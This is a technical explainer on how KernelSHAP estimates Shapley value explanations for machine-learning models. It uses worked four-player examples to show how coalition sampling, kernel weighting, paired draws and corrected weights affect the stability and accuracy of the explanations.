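# Coalition sampling for Shapley explanations: how mask weighting and the choice of regression affect stability

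## Shapley values, coalitions and what stability means

A Shapley explanation divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. If a lender's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30% when the average applicant's risk is 12%, the explanation splits the extra 18 points between income, existing debt, age and any other inputs, giving each a positive or negative share. Lloyd Shapley worked out the rule for the split in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which several people earn something jointly and have to settle who deserves how much. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth" of that player to a coalition formed at random. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, a paper on a software package of that name, trace the use of the rule on model predictions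 to Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko in 2010. It became popular with Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, whose method and software library are both called SHAP.

The exact calculation is too slow for most models, so the common tools estimate the shares from a random sample of coalitions. Two runs of the same tool on the same prediction can therefore give different shares, and sometimes different inputs come out as most important.

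### Players, coalitions and the value function

A player is anything that receives credit, such as a column of a table, a node in a graph or a passage of text. A coalition is a subset of players treated as present while the rest are treated as absent, and its size is the number of players present. A mask represents a coalition as ones and zeros, so with four players the coalition {1, 3} has the mask 1010. The value function v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S. For a group of people, v(S) might be an amount of money. For a model, it is the average output when only the inputs in S hold their actual values.

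Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so something has to stand in for the absent ones. The usual stand-in is background data, a set of rows often taken from the training data. For each coalition the tool keeps the explained input's own values for the features in S, copies the remaining values from a background row and runs the model. It does this for every background row and averages the outputs. In symbols, for a model f and an input x, that is the definition Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, use:

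v(S) = E[ f(features in S as in x, all other features random) ]

Lundberg and Lee used a second definition of v(S), a conditional expectation in which the absent features vary only in ways that fit the present ones. Lundberg and Lee's estimation method ignores that dependence, as Jullum and colleagues point out, so it feeds the model combinations of values that may never occur in reality. The two definitions can give very different Shapley values. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) gives an example with the linear model −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1). With independent features centred on zero, the Shapley values are −2, 1.5 and 0.5. With strongly correlated features and the conditional definition, they are −0.39, −0.03 and 0.41. This difference is not due to sampling error, and better sampling only brings an estimate closer to the values implied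 by the chosen value function.

### A game with four players

The model f(x) = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂ has four features but ignores x₃ and x₄. Suppose the prediction to explain is at (1, 1, 1, 1), and the background data is a single row of zeros. A present feature then equals 1 and an absent one equals 0, so the value function v is 2 if player 1 is present, plus 4 if players 1 and 2 are both present. Player 1 alone is worth 2, player 2 alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 6. Players 3 and 4 never change the value.

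A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which v rises when the player joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This amount depends on which players are already in the coalition, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the players could join. Four players can join in 24 orders. In 12 of them player 1 joins before player 2 and adds 2; in the other 12 it joins after player 2 and adds 2 + 4 = 6, so its average is 4. Player 2 adds 0 when it joins before player 1 and 4 when it joins after, so its average is 2. The Shapley values are (4, 2, 0, 0).

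Many orders give the same marginal contribution, because only the set of earlier arrivals matters and not their sequence. Grouping them produces the standard formula, in which n is the number of players and s the size of S:

φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before player i. For n = 4 it equals 1/4 when S has zero or three members and 1/12 when S has one or two. For player 1, the coalitions without player 2 are the empty one, {3}, {4} and {3, 4}. Their shares add up to 1/4 + 3/12 = 1/2. The four coalitions with player 2 make up the other half, so φ₁ = ½ × 2 + ½ × 6 = 4 again.

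The values add up to 6, which is v(all players) − v(none). This efficiency property holds in every game. Players who never change the outcome get zero, players who contribute identically get equal shares, and a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. We can check the example using the last property, since player 1 keeps the 2 it earns alone and players 1 and 2 split the joint 4 evenly.

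The choice of background data also affects stability. Herren and colleagues show that the Shapley values for several background rows are the average of the values for each row separately. If we add a second background row, (0, 1, 0, 0), to the example, feature 2 has the same value in that row as in the input being explained, so its Shapley value for that row is 0. The values for that row are (6, 0, 0, 0), and the average over the two rows is (5, 1, 0, 0). A tool that picks new background rows on each run will therefore give values that vary between runs, even if it evaluates every coalition. The study of repeated runs on credit and health data, discussed later, measures this effect.

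### Why exact computation takes 2ⁿ evaluations

The formula for each player's Shapley value runs over the 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions that exclude the player and needs the value of each one with and without that player, so it uses all 2ⁿ coalitions. The value v(S) of a coalition of size s enters φᵢ with the factor 1/(s C(n, s)) if player i belongs to S and −1/((n − s) C(n, s)) if not, where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. Neither factor is ever zero, so a change in any single v(S) changes the Shapley values, and no coalition can safely be skipped without some assumption about the model.

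Four players need only 16 evaluations, but twenty need 1,048,576. With 100 background rows, that comes to about 105 million model predictions for one explanation. Thirty players need more than a billion evaluations, even before counting the background rows. Some kinds of model have shortcuts. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give a feature's Shapley value directly as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. A tool that must work for any model can't rely on such shortcuts, so it evaluates only a sample of coalitions. The number of coalitions it evaluates for one explanation is its budget.

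### The same values from a regression

Averaging marginal contributions is one way to use a sample. The more popular way fits a surrogate model, a simple stand-in for v whose coefficients serve as the explanation. The usual surrogate is additive:

g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the players i in S

It has a starting level plus a fixed amount per player, with no joint effects. Weighted least squares chooses the coefficients: it minimises the sum of squared gaps between g(S) and v(S), with each gap counting according to a weight. With one particular set of weights, and all 2ⁿ coalitions in the fit, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. That weight is the Shapley kernel:

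w(s) = (n − 1) / ( C(n, s) × s × (n − s) )

It is infinite for the empty coalition and for the full one. An infinite weight means the surrogate has to match v exactly at those two points, so φ₀ = v(none), and the other coefficients must add up to v(all players) − v(none). The second condition is the efficiency constraint. Lundberg and Lee suggest using the two conditions to eliminate two unknowns before fitting; Jullum and colleagues note that a large finite weight such as one million will also do. For the four-player game the whole regression looks like this:

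| Size | Coalitions and their values | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none: 0 | constraint |
| 1 | {1}: 2; {2}, {3}, {4}: 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | {1,2}: 6; {1,3}, {1,4}: 2; {2,3}, {2,4}, {3,4}: 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}: 6; {1,3,4}: 2; {2,3,4}: 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | all: 6 | constraint |

The very small and very large coalitions weigh most, and for larger n the contrast grows steeply.

Lundberg and Lee brought this kernel into machine learning, but game theorists had the result earlier. In *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, Faigle and Grabisch (2016) credit Charnes and colleagues with solving the constrained problem in 1988 for any positive weights that depend only on coalition size, and with obtaining the Shapley value as one case. Lundberg and Lee note in a footnote that they came across the parallel while preparing their paper.

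Why should a regression and an average over arrival orders agree? Lundberg and Lee offer an intuition: the Shapley formula is a difference of means, and a mean is itself a least-squares fit. The algebra is short enough to sketch. The kernel depends only on size, so the fit has no way to distinguish one player from another except through v. Herren and colleagues, who give the full proof, show that the constrained solution then collapses to a simple expression. Let Tᵢ be the weighted sum of v(S) over all coalitions of sizes 1 to n − 1 that contain player i, and let T̄ be the average of these sums over the players. Then

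φᵢ = (v(all players) − v(none)) / n + [ n / (n − 1) ] × (Tᵢ − T̄)

Each player's Shapley value is an equal share of the total, adjusted up or down according to the values of the coalitions containing that player. In the example the equal share is 6/4 = 1.5. The sums are 5.25 for player 1, 3.75 for player 2 and 2.25 each for players 3 and 4, with an average of 3.375. So player 1 gets 1.5 + (4/3) × 1.875 = 4, player 2 gets 1.5 + (4/3) × 0.375 = 2, and players 3 and 4 each get 1.5 − (4/3) × 1.125 = 0.

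The result in the example holds in general, as the factor on each v(S) in the expression shows. That factor is w(s)(n − s)/(n − 1) if i belongs to S and −w(s)s/(n − 1) if it does not. The Shapley kernel is the weight w(s) that turns these into 1/(s C(n, s)) and −1/((n − s) C(n, s)), the same two factors as in the Shapley formula above.

The four-player game is an easy case because its only joint effect involves two players. Herren and colleagues show that for models with nothing beyond pairwise effects, the coalitions of size 1 and n − 1 alone return the exact values. Equal weights on all 14 middle coalitions would also give (4, 2, 0, 0) here. The kernel matters in a game whose value is 6 when players 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise. Its interaction order, the number of players that must be present together for a joint effect to appear, is three. The Shapley values are (2, 2, 2,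 0), but equal weights give (1.875, 1.875, 1.875, 0.375), which credits player 4 for a payoff it does not influence.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

When the regression uses a sample of coalitions instead of the full set, its answer can change from run to run. The efficiency constraint reduces the four coefficients to three unknowns, so the smallest sample that can determine an answer is three well-chosen coalitions. Suppose one run of the four-player game draws {1}, {3} and {4}, with values 2, 0 and 0. Then φ₁ = 2, φ₃ = 0 and φ₄ = 0, and the constraint requires φ₂ = 4, so the explanation is (2, 4, 0, 0). If another run draws {3}, {4} and {2, 3, 4}, all worth 0, the explanation is (6, 0, 0, 0). Player 2's attribution drops from the largest of the four to zero, although the model, input and background row are the same in both runs.

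A tool that picks one of these two samples at random, with equal chances, gives the correct answer, (4, 2, 0, 0), on average. Bias is the gap between an estimator's average answer and the true values, so this tool has none. Its variance is the expected squared distance between a single run and the average run. Each run is off by 2 on player 1 and by 2 on player 2, so the variance is 4 + 4 = 8. A tool that always uses {1}, {3} and {4} has no variance, since every run returns (2, 4, 0, 0), but its squared bias is 8.

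Mean squared error, the expected squared distance from the true values, does not separate the two tools. It is 8 for both, because, as Covert and Lee write out for Shapley estimates,

mean squared error = variance + squared bias

A perfectly repeatable explanation can thus be as wrong as an erratic one, because repeatability depends only on variance. Reducing variance reduces error as long as the bias does not change, but some methods that produce identical answers on every run do so by introducing a systematic error. Consistency means that the estimate converges to the true values as the sample grows, which guarantees little about accuracy at a small sampling budget.

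In practice, researchers measure bias and variance by running an estimator many times. Covert and Lee ran their estimators 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset and compared the results with reference values from a much longer run. One of their estimators is provably unbiased, but its measured bias was still above zero because an average over 250 noisy runs is slightly off. A small measured bias may therefore be noise.

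### Comparing two runs

Stability is how closely explanations agree when the same method is run again on the same model and input. Users can always check this by rerunning the tool, though they rarely have the true values to compare against. Several measures of stability are in use, and they can give conflicting results. Suppose two runs on the four-player game return (4.3, 1.8, −0.2, 0.1) and (3.6, 2.1, 0.1, 0.2). Both add up to 6, as the constraint requires.

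The Euclidean distance between the two is the square root of the summed squared differences, here about 0.82. The expected squared distance between two independent runs is twice the variance. The distance is in the units of the model's output, so 0.82 is hard to interpret without knowing that the total to divide is 6.

Jaccard overlap compares the sets of features that different runs select, ignoring the sizes of the values. It divides the number of features that all runs select by the number that at least one run selects, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 when no feature appears in every run. "Selected" may mean features with non-zero coefficients, if the tool limits how many it reports, or the top k by absolute value. In the example, the top two features are the same in both runs, so the overlap is 1. The top three are players 1, 2 and 3 in one run and 1, 2 and 4 in the other, so the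 overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. The choice of k can therefore decide whether a method looks stable, and here the runs disagree only about players 3 and 4, whose true values are zero.

*Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) uses the non-zero version. For one row of a dataset of dry beans, with a budget of 200 coalitions and four features per explanation, it reports an overlap of 0.74 across 20 runs of KernelSHAP, the SHAP library's sampled regression. That figure is presumably an average over smaller groups of runs, because a single Jaccard calculation on sets of four features can give 1 or 0.6 but nothing in between. The size of the groups matters because adding runs can never enlarge the common set or shrink the combined one, which makes an overlap across 20 runs a stricter test than one across two.

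Rank measures compare the order of the features. Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)), where d is each feature's difference in rank between the two runs and n is the number of features. Kendall's tau is the number of feature pairs that the two runs order alike minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. In the example only players 3 and 4 swap places, so Spearman's correlation is 0.8 and Kendall's tau is 4/6, about 0.67. Both drop because of noise around zero, yet both would stay at 1 if the only difference between the runs were that player 1's value doubled in one of them. A rank measure therefore suits someone who uses an ordered list of reasons, such as a loan officer, but is poorly suited to someone who needs the amounts.

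None of these measures robustness, a term often used alongside stability and sometimes in place of it. For Kelodjou and colleagues, stability concerns reruns on the same input, while robustness concerns whether similar but not identical inputs get similar explanations. They regard stability as necessary for robustness, which seems right, since a tool that gives different explanations for the same input is unlikely to give similar ones for two neighbouring inputs. But stability does not guarantee robustness. In the four-player game, if x₂ falls from 1 to 0, the exact values change from (4, 2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0, 0), and every exact run reproduces the change. If the model has a sharp threshold, a tiny change of input can have the same effect, and an explanation that hid the change would misrepresent the model.

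### Where the disagreement between runs comes from

With the background data held fixed, v(S) is a single number for each coalition, so the regression has no measurement noise. Two runs differ because they sample different coalitions and the additive surrogate does not fit v exactly. If v were additive, any sample with enough coalitions to determine the coefficients would return the exact Shapley values. In the four-player game, the additive surrogate with coefficients (4, 2, 0, 0) is too high by 2 at each of the eight coalitions that contain exactly one of players 1 and 2, and it is exact everywhere else. A sampled fit depends on which of those eight coalitions are in the sample, and in what proportion.

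A tool's designer can influence stability through three choices. The first is which coalitions the tool evaluates, and whether it draws them independently, in pairs or according to a fixed quota for each size. The second is how to apply the kernel. The tool can use it to set how often it draws each coalition or as an explicit weight in the regression, and the two are not equivalent with a finite sample. The third is the fitted model, which may be the additive surrogate, a version that sets some coefficients to zero, or a richer one with joint effects. A surrogate with an extra term for players 1 and 2 together would fit the four-player game perfectly, so any adequate sample would recover the 2 and the 4, and from them the exact Shapley values.

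## KernelSHAP in the SHAP library: how it draws and weights coalitions

Most people run KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's sampled version of the regression, through the SHAP Python library. The library evaluates certain coalitions on every run, draws the rest at random, and weights the two groups differently. The reasons stem from a choice in designing any sampled regression, which is whether to apply the kernel through the sampling probabilities or the regression weights.

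### Drawing with the kernel or weighting with it

A sampler can draw every coalition with equal probability and multiply each squared error in the regression by the kernel weight w(s), or it can draw coalitions with probabilities proportional to w(s) and weight every draw equally. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, call the second method the "KernelSHAP trick". Drawing by w(s) and also weighting the errors by w(s) would apply the kernel twice and solve a different regression.

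Both fits approach the Shapley values as the sample grows. Under uniform draws, the expected loss per draw is the sum of w(S) × (squared error at S) over all coalitions, divided by the number of coalitions. Under kernel draws, it is the same sum divided by the total of the weights. The two losses differ only by a constant factor, so the Shapley values minimize both.

KernelSHAP can sample coalitions by kernel weight without listing all 2ⁿ of them. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024) describes the usual method, which first draws a size s with probability proportional to (n − 1)/(s(n − s)), the kernel weight times the number of coalitions of that size, and then picks s of the n players at random.

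The two versions differ in how much the answer varies from run to run. With ten players there are 1,022 coalitions besides the empty and the full one:

| Size | Coalitions | Kernel weight of each | Share of uniform draws | Share of kernel draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1000 | 1.0% | 19.6% |
| 2 | 45 | 0.0125 | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.0036 | 11.7% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 210 | 0.0018 | 20.5% | 7.4% |
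| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 24.7% | 7.1% |

Sizes 6 to 9 mirror sizes 4 to 1. Uniform draws go mostly to the middle sizes, where most of the coalitions are, but a coalition of size 1 weighs 70 times as much in the regression as one of size 5. Of 1,000 uniform draws, only about 20 fall on sizes 1 and 9, yet those draws account for 39% of the total weight. On average, seven or eight of the 20 coalitions of these sizes are never drawn, and which ones are missing varies from run to run. Drawing in proportion to kernel weight would put about 393 of the 1,000 draws on these 20 coalitions.

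A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish puts a number on the loss. It converts unequally weighted observations into an equivalent number of equally weighted ones:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective size of 1,000 draws is 1,000 if they all have the same weight and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. For uniform draws with ten players, the average weight is 0.00498 and the average squared weight is 0.000214, so the effective size of 1,000 draws is about 1,000 × 0.00498² / 0.000214, or 116.

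Kish's formula is only a rough guide here, because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being averaged. In a regression, the loss of precision also depends on where the additive surrogate fits v poorly. If the fit is worst for middle-sized coalitions, uniform draws lose less than the formula suggests. The formula also counts draws, but the computing time goes into evaluating coalitions, and a repeated draw needs no new evaluation. A thousand uniform draws reach about 638 different coalitions, while a thousand kernel draws reach only about 409. With 638 evaluations, a kernel sampler could make roughly 2,200 draws, so the formula understates its advantage by ignoring repeats.

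Merrick and Taly report that in practice a small fraction of the coalitions is enough to estimate the values well with either kind of draw. But the models in their case studies had only five features, and even with five players, 1,000 uniform draws are equivalent to only about 758 equally weighted ones. The difference grows quickly with the number of players. With 20 players, the 40 coalitions of sizes 1 and 19 have 30% of the kernel weight, and 1,000 uniform draws have a 96% chance of including none of them.

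### How the fit turns draws into attributions

Covert and Lee write out the solution for kernel draws with equal weights. Let z be a mask written as a column of ones and zeros. The fit needs two averages over the draws:

Â = average of z zᵀ

b̂ = average of z × (v(z) − v(none))

The entry of Â for players i and j is the share of draws that contain both, and each diagonal entry is the share that contain that player. The entry of b̂ for player i is the average of v(S) − v(none) over all drawn coalitions S, counting a draw as zero if player i is absent. Without the efficiency constraint, the attributions would be Â⁻¹b̂. Enforcing the constraint subtracts the same number from every entry of b̂ before the multiplication, chosen so that the attributions add up to v(all players) − v(none).

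The expected value of Â is known in advance. Under kernel draws, each player is present half the time on average, and in a game of four, two given players appear together in 5/22 of the draws. Replacing the sampled shares with these exact ones makes the estimator provably unbiased, but in Covert and Lee's census-income experiment it raised the variance considerably, while the bias of the ordinary version was negligible.

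A game without joint effects shows why. In such a game, v(S) − v(none) is the sum of the Shapley values φ of the players in S, so b̂ = Âφ for any set of draws, and multiplying by Â⁻¹ returns φ exactly. If a run happens to draw player 3 too often, the excess appears in both Â and b̂ and cancels. With the exact shares in place of Â, the excess appears only in b̂ and causes errors in the attributions.

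The cancellation makes the ordinary version hard to analyse, because its expected value involves the inverse of one random quantity multiplied by another. Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that the sampled fit estimates the Shapley values. Covert and Lee later proved consistency for any game with bounded values, but not unbiasedness. In their experiments, nearly all of the error came from variance. When bias is this small, the disagreement between reruns of the plain estimator is as good a guide to accuracy as to stability.

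### What the library does with its budget

The SHAP library evaluates some coalition sizes exhaustively and samples the rest from the kernel. Olsen and Jullum give the most detailed account of this procedure, based on the code of version 0.46.0. The library starts with coalitions of sizes 1 and n − 1 and works inward. At each step it multiplies the remaining budget by the probability that one kernel draw hits a given coalition of that size. The product is the expected number of times that random sampling with the same budget would hit each of these coalitions. If it is at least one, the library evaluates all of them. Otherwise it stops enumerating and uses the remaining budget for random draws from the remaining sizes.

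Olsen and Jullum work through an example with ten features and a budget of 100 coalitions. Each coalition of size 1 or 9 has probability 0.0196 under the kernel, so its expected count in 100 draws is 1.96. Because this is at least one, the library includes all 20 of these coalitions, which leaves 80 evaluations. It then rescales the probabilities of the other sizes to sum to one. Each coalition of size 2 or 8 now has probability 0.00404, and its expected count in 80 draws is only 0.32, so the library draws the remaining 80 coalitions at random from sizes 2 to 8. It includes every coalition of sizes 2 and 8 only once the budget reaches 268, although there are just 90 of them. Olsen and Jullum also tried enumerating each size as soon as the budget could cover it. This worked well at budgets that left nothing to sample but erratically at others, a problem discussed further in the section on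 ST-SHAP and stratified sampling.

In the random part, the library draws a coalition size according to the kernel and then a coalition of that size. If that coalition has already been drawn, the library adds one to its count. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026), a paper on explaining models trained on database tables, describes the same rule: a repeat raises the weight of the existing regression row instead of adding a new one. The fit is the same either way, because three identical rows affect it as much as one row with weight three. The rule saves model evaluations, and the budget counts only distinct coalitions.

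The library then rescales the counts, because they are whole numbers and would otherwise far outweigh the enumerated coalitions, which carry kernel probabilities such as 0.0196. In the example, the 20 enumerated coalitions hold 39% of the kernel weight. The library keeps that share and scales the counts so that the weights of the random coalitions add up to the other 61%. If the 80 random coalitions came up once each, each would weigh 0.0076. For a coalition of size 5, that is 27 times its weight in the full regression, which is reasonable because it represents many coalitions that the library never evaluates.

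The library limits the number of random draws to four times the evaluations left for random sampling, so a user can get fewer distinct coalitions than the budget allows. Olsen and Jullum switched this limit off for their comparisons. Sampling would reach the limit much more often without the enumeration, because a purely random sampler keeps drawing the same very small and very large coalitions. With 20 features, Olsen and Jullum's paired sampler needed 80.7 million draws on average to collect all 1,048,576 coalitions, compared with 2.3 million with the library's enumeration.

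### Where sampling noise begins under the default budget

SHAP's documentation gives the default budget as 2M + 2048 coalitions, where M is the number of features. Each coalition is evaluated on every background row, so one explanation with 12 features and 100 background rows takes about 207,000 model predictions. For larger problems, the documentation recommends using a single reference row or summarizing the background data with k-means clustering, which replaces the rows with a few representative ones.

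With 11 features the default budget is 2,070, and only 2,046 coalitions exist besides the empty and full ones. The library evaluates all of them, and with fixed background data the result is the same on every run. With 12 features there are 4,094 coalitions and a budget of 2,072, so coalition sampling noise starts there. Applying the library's rule to a few sizes of problem gives this picture:

| Features | Coalitions | Default budget | Sizes enumerated | Random part | Kernel weight enumerated |
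|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,046 | 2,070 | all | none | 100% |
| 12 | 4,094 | 2,072 | 1–3 and 9–11 | 1,476 of 3,498 | 71% |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 2,088 | 1, 2, 18 and 19 | 1,668 of 1,048,154 | 45% |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 2,108 | 1 and 29 | 2,048 of about 1.07 billion | 26% |

By default, the number of coalitions the library evaluates barely grows with the number of features, so the result depends more on random sampling as features are added. With 12 features, the library evaluates about half of all coalitions. With 30, it evaluates about one in 500,000, and randomly drawn coalitions carry three quarters of the weight in the regression.

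A larger sampling budget reduces the variation between runs, but slowly. Covert and Lee prove that the variance of their unbiased version is inversely proportional to the number of draws, and they assume the same rate for the ordinary version. Halving the typical gap between runs would then take about four times the budget, or some 8,400 coalitions for a model with 30 features. Fixing the random seed makes reruns identical, but it only repeats one arbitrary run and doesn't reduce its error.

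Since version 0.47.0, the library has also reduced each explanation to ten features by default. This adds further instability, which is covered in the section on Lasso.

### Whether the random part adds complements

Covert and Lee's formulas for ordinary KernelSHAP assume independent draws, but the library does not draw all its coalitions independently. According to Olsen and Jullum, version 0.46.0 adds the complement of each randomly drawn coalition, so a draw of {2, 5} among ten features also adds the coalition of the other eight. Herren and colleagues likewise describe the library's default as paired sampling.

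The one exception is a coalition containing exactly half the features, whose complement the library does not add. Olsen and Jullum could not tell whether this was a design choice or an oversight. With 12 features, coalitions of size 6 hold about 19% of the kernel weight left to the random part, so roughly a fifth of the random coalitions have no guaranteed partner. With 11 or 13 features, no coalition can contain exactly half, so every random coalition has a partner.

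Other libraries implement KernelSHAP differently. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, builds its version on LIME, an older method that also fits a simple model to perturbed inputs, and supplies its own mask generator and weighting function. Results reported for "KernelSHAP" may therefore come from independent draws, the SHAP library's mixture, or another scheme. The difference matters most when KernelSHAP is the baseline for a new method, because independent draws are easier to beat.

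### Unstable fits in the four-player game

In the four-player game, whose Shapley values are (4, 2, 0, 0), suppose an independent sampler draws the coalitions {1}, {2} and {3}. Their values are 2, 0 and 0, so the regression assigns 2, 0 and 0 to players 1, 2 and 3. Player 4 is in none of these coalitions, so only the efficiency constraint determines its value, and it receives the remaining 4 of the total of 6. The resulting explanation, (2, 0, 0, 4), ranks player 4 as the most important feature even though it has no effect on the model.

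Now suppose the draws are {2, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}, with values 0, 2 and 6. Removing player 1 from the full coalition lowers the value by 6, removing player 2 lowers it by 4, and removing player 3 leaves it unchanged. These reductions add up to 10, but the constraint requires the attributions to sum to 6, so player 4 gets −4. The explanation is (6, 4, 0, −4).

In both runs, the misplaced amount is the joint effect of players 1 and 2, which is worth 4. Neither player produces it alone, so the small coalitions leave it out. The large coalitions count it twice, because it disappears when either player leaves. The average of the two explanations is (4, 2, 0, 0), and the section on paired sampling shows why fitting the six coalitions together gives the same result.

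With its default budget, the library would evaluate all 14 coalitions and return the exact values. A budget of 12 brings back some noise. The library automatically includes the eight coalitions of sizes 1 and 3, since 12 times their probability of 1/11 each is just above one. It then draws four of the six coalitions of size 2 at random, without adding their complements because 2 is the middle size. If it draws {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3} once each, the fit returns (3.73, 2.27, −0.27, 0.27), which is worse than the exact (4, 2, 0, 0) that the eight enumerated coalitions alone would have given.

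The counts also add noise. Jullum and colleagues point out that coalitions of the same size can easily end up with different weights, because chance decides how often each one is drawn. If {1, 3} is drawn twice before the sampler has found its four coalitions, its weight doubles and the explanation becomes (3.63, 2.38, −0.38, 0.38), even though the twelve coalitions and their values are the same as before.

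## Replacing random sampling counts with fixed weights

Olsen and Jullum aim to remove the noise from random counts, as when the sampler drew {1, 3} twice in the last example. They keep the sampled coalitions and change only their weights in the regression, so their method needs no extra model evaluations.

### How chance gets into the weights

Weighting each coalition by its count is correct on average, because the expected count is proportional to the kernel, but the counts in a single run can be far from their averages. With ten features and 100 kernel draws, the count of a coalition of size 1 or 9 averages 1.96, as in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.0196 × 0.9804), or about 1.4. The exact regression gives all 20 of these coalitions the same weight, but a typical run misses about three of them, draws eleven once or twice, and draws the other six three times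 or more.

Repeated draws only make the regression fit v more closely at the coalitions that happened to come up often. The problem persists even when the sampler has found every coalition. Suppose it has evaluated all 14 coalitions of the four-player game and its weights match the kernel, except that {1, 3} has twice its proper weight. The fit then returns (3.86, 2.14, −0.14, 0.14) instead of the exact (4, 2, 0, 0). The relative counts settle down as the number of draws grows, but Olsen and Jullum found that this takes a very long time in practice.

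### The corrected weight

Olsen and Jullum's replacement depends on a coalition's size and on the total number of draws L, but not on how often the sampler drew that particular coalition. It starts from p, the kernel weight of the coalition scaled so that the weights of all coalitions add up to one. The sampler misses the coalition on one draw with probability 1 − p and on all L draws with probability (1 − p)ᴸ. It therefore draws the coalition at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ, and the corrected weight divides p by this:

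corrected weight = p / (1 − (1 − p)ᴸ)

The tool then rescales the weights of the sampled coalitions to sum to one. For ten features and 100 draws, the calculation gives these weights before rescaling:

| Size | Kernel probability p | Chance of at least one draw | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 0.01964 | 86% | 0.0228 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.00245 | 22% | 0.0113 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.00070 | 6.8% | 0.0104 |
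| 4 or 6 | 0.00035 | 3.4% | 0.0102 |
| 5 | 0.00028 | 2.8% | 0.0101 |

The correction reduces the ratio between the weights of a size-1 coalition and a size-5 coalition from 70 to about 2.2. The sampler reaches only about one in 36 of the coalitions of size 5, so each one it reaches must represent about 36. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they divide each sampled unit's weight by the probability that the unit enters the sample (Aanes, 2026, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*).

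Multiplied by L, the corrected weight for a given size is the average number of draws among coalitions of that size that are drawn at least once. In the example, this average is 2.28 for size 1 and 1.01 for size 5. The correction therefore replaces each coalition's own count, which may be one or five, with the average for its size.

As the number of draws grows, the chance that a coalition is drawn at least once approaches 1, and its corrected weight approaches p. The ratio between the weights for coalition sizes 1 and 5 rises to 17 with 1,000 draws and to 66 with 10,000, close to the kernel's 70. Once the sample includes every coalition, the fit therefore nearly matches the exact regression.

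Olsen and Jullum mostly apply the formula to paired draws, in which each drawn coalition brings its complement with it. L sampled coalitions then come from L/2 draws, and each draw has probability 2p of producing a given pair, so the weight becomes:

corrected weight for paired draws = 2p / (1 − (1 − 2p)^(L/2))

The 2 in the numerator disappears when the tool rescales the weights. With 100 coalitions from 50 paired draws, the ratio between the weights for sizes 1 and 5 is again about 2.2.

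The weights still vary slightly between runs because the sampler keeps drawing until it has the required number of distinct coalitions, and L depends on how many repeats occur. In an earlier version of their paper, Olsen and Jullum replaced L with its expected value, which lowered the error only slightly. Beyond ten features, they couldn't compute the expected value exactly in reasonable time, so they averaged 1,000 simulated values.

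### The strategies compared

Olsen and Jullum compare six strategies. In their names, "c-kernel" stands for the corrected kernel weight and "PySHAP" for the SHAP library's own procedure.

| Strategy | Coalitions | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Independent draws | Number of draws |
| Paired | Draws and their complements | Number of draws of the coalition or its complement |
| Paired c-kernel | As in Paired | Corrected weight |
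| PySHAP | The library's mix of enumerated and random coalitions | Kernel weights for the enumerated ones, scaled counts for the rest |
| PySHAP* | As in PySHAP, but with complements for coalitions of half the features too | As in PySHAP |
| PySHAP* c-kernel | As in PySHAP* | Kernel weights for the enumerated ones, corrected weights for the rest |

The earlier version of the paper also tested two simpler ways of fixing the weights. "Paired average" gives all sampled coalitions of the same size their average count. "Paired kernel" gives each sampled coalition its plain kernel weight p. This second method did badly unless the sample contained nearly all coalitions, because it applies the kernel twice.

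Paired average performed almost as well as the corrected weight. The difference was noticeable mainly at large budgets, and Olsen and Jullum consider it too small to matter in practice. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from weighting coalitions of the same size equally rather than from the exact formula.

### How much the error falls

Measuring the error requires the exact Shapley values, which limited Olsen and Jullum to problems where they could evaluate every coalition. They ran three experiments, all with the conditional definition of v(S):

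- An XGBoost model (an ensemble of decision trees) with 10 features and 1,000 predictions to explain. The simulated data had four levels of correlation between features, from 0 to 0.9, and the function behind it included joint effects of up to four features. They repeated each strategy 500 times.
- A linear model with 20 features and 250 predictions, with the same four levels of correlation within blocks of features and 150 repeats. A formula gave v(S) directly for all 1,048,576 coalitions.
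- A real dataset on red wine with 11 features and 500 repeats, with random forests estimating v(S).

The simulations computed each v(S) once and reused it for every strategy, so the strategies differed only in which coalitions they used and how they weighted them. The error measure was the mean absolute error between the estimated and exact Shapley values over all features, predictions and repeats.

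To reach the same accuracy, PySHAP* c-kernel needed 50% to 95% fewer coalitions than Unique, 25% to 50% fewer than Paired, and 5% to 50% fewer than PySHAP. Running time falls roughly in proportion.

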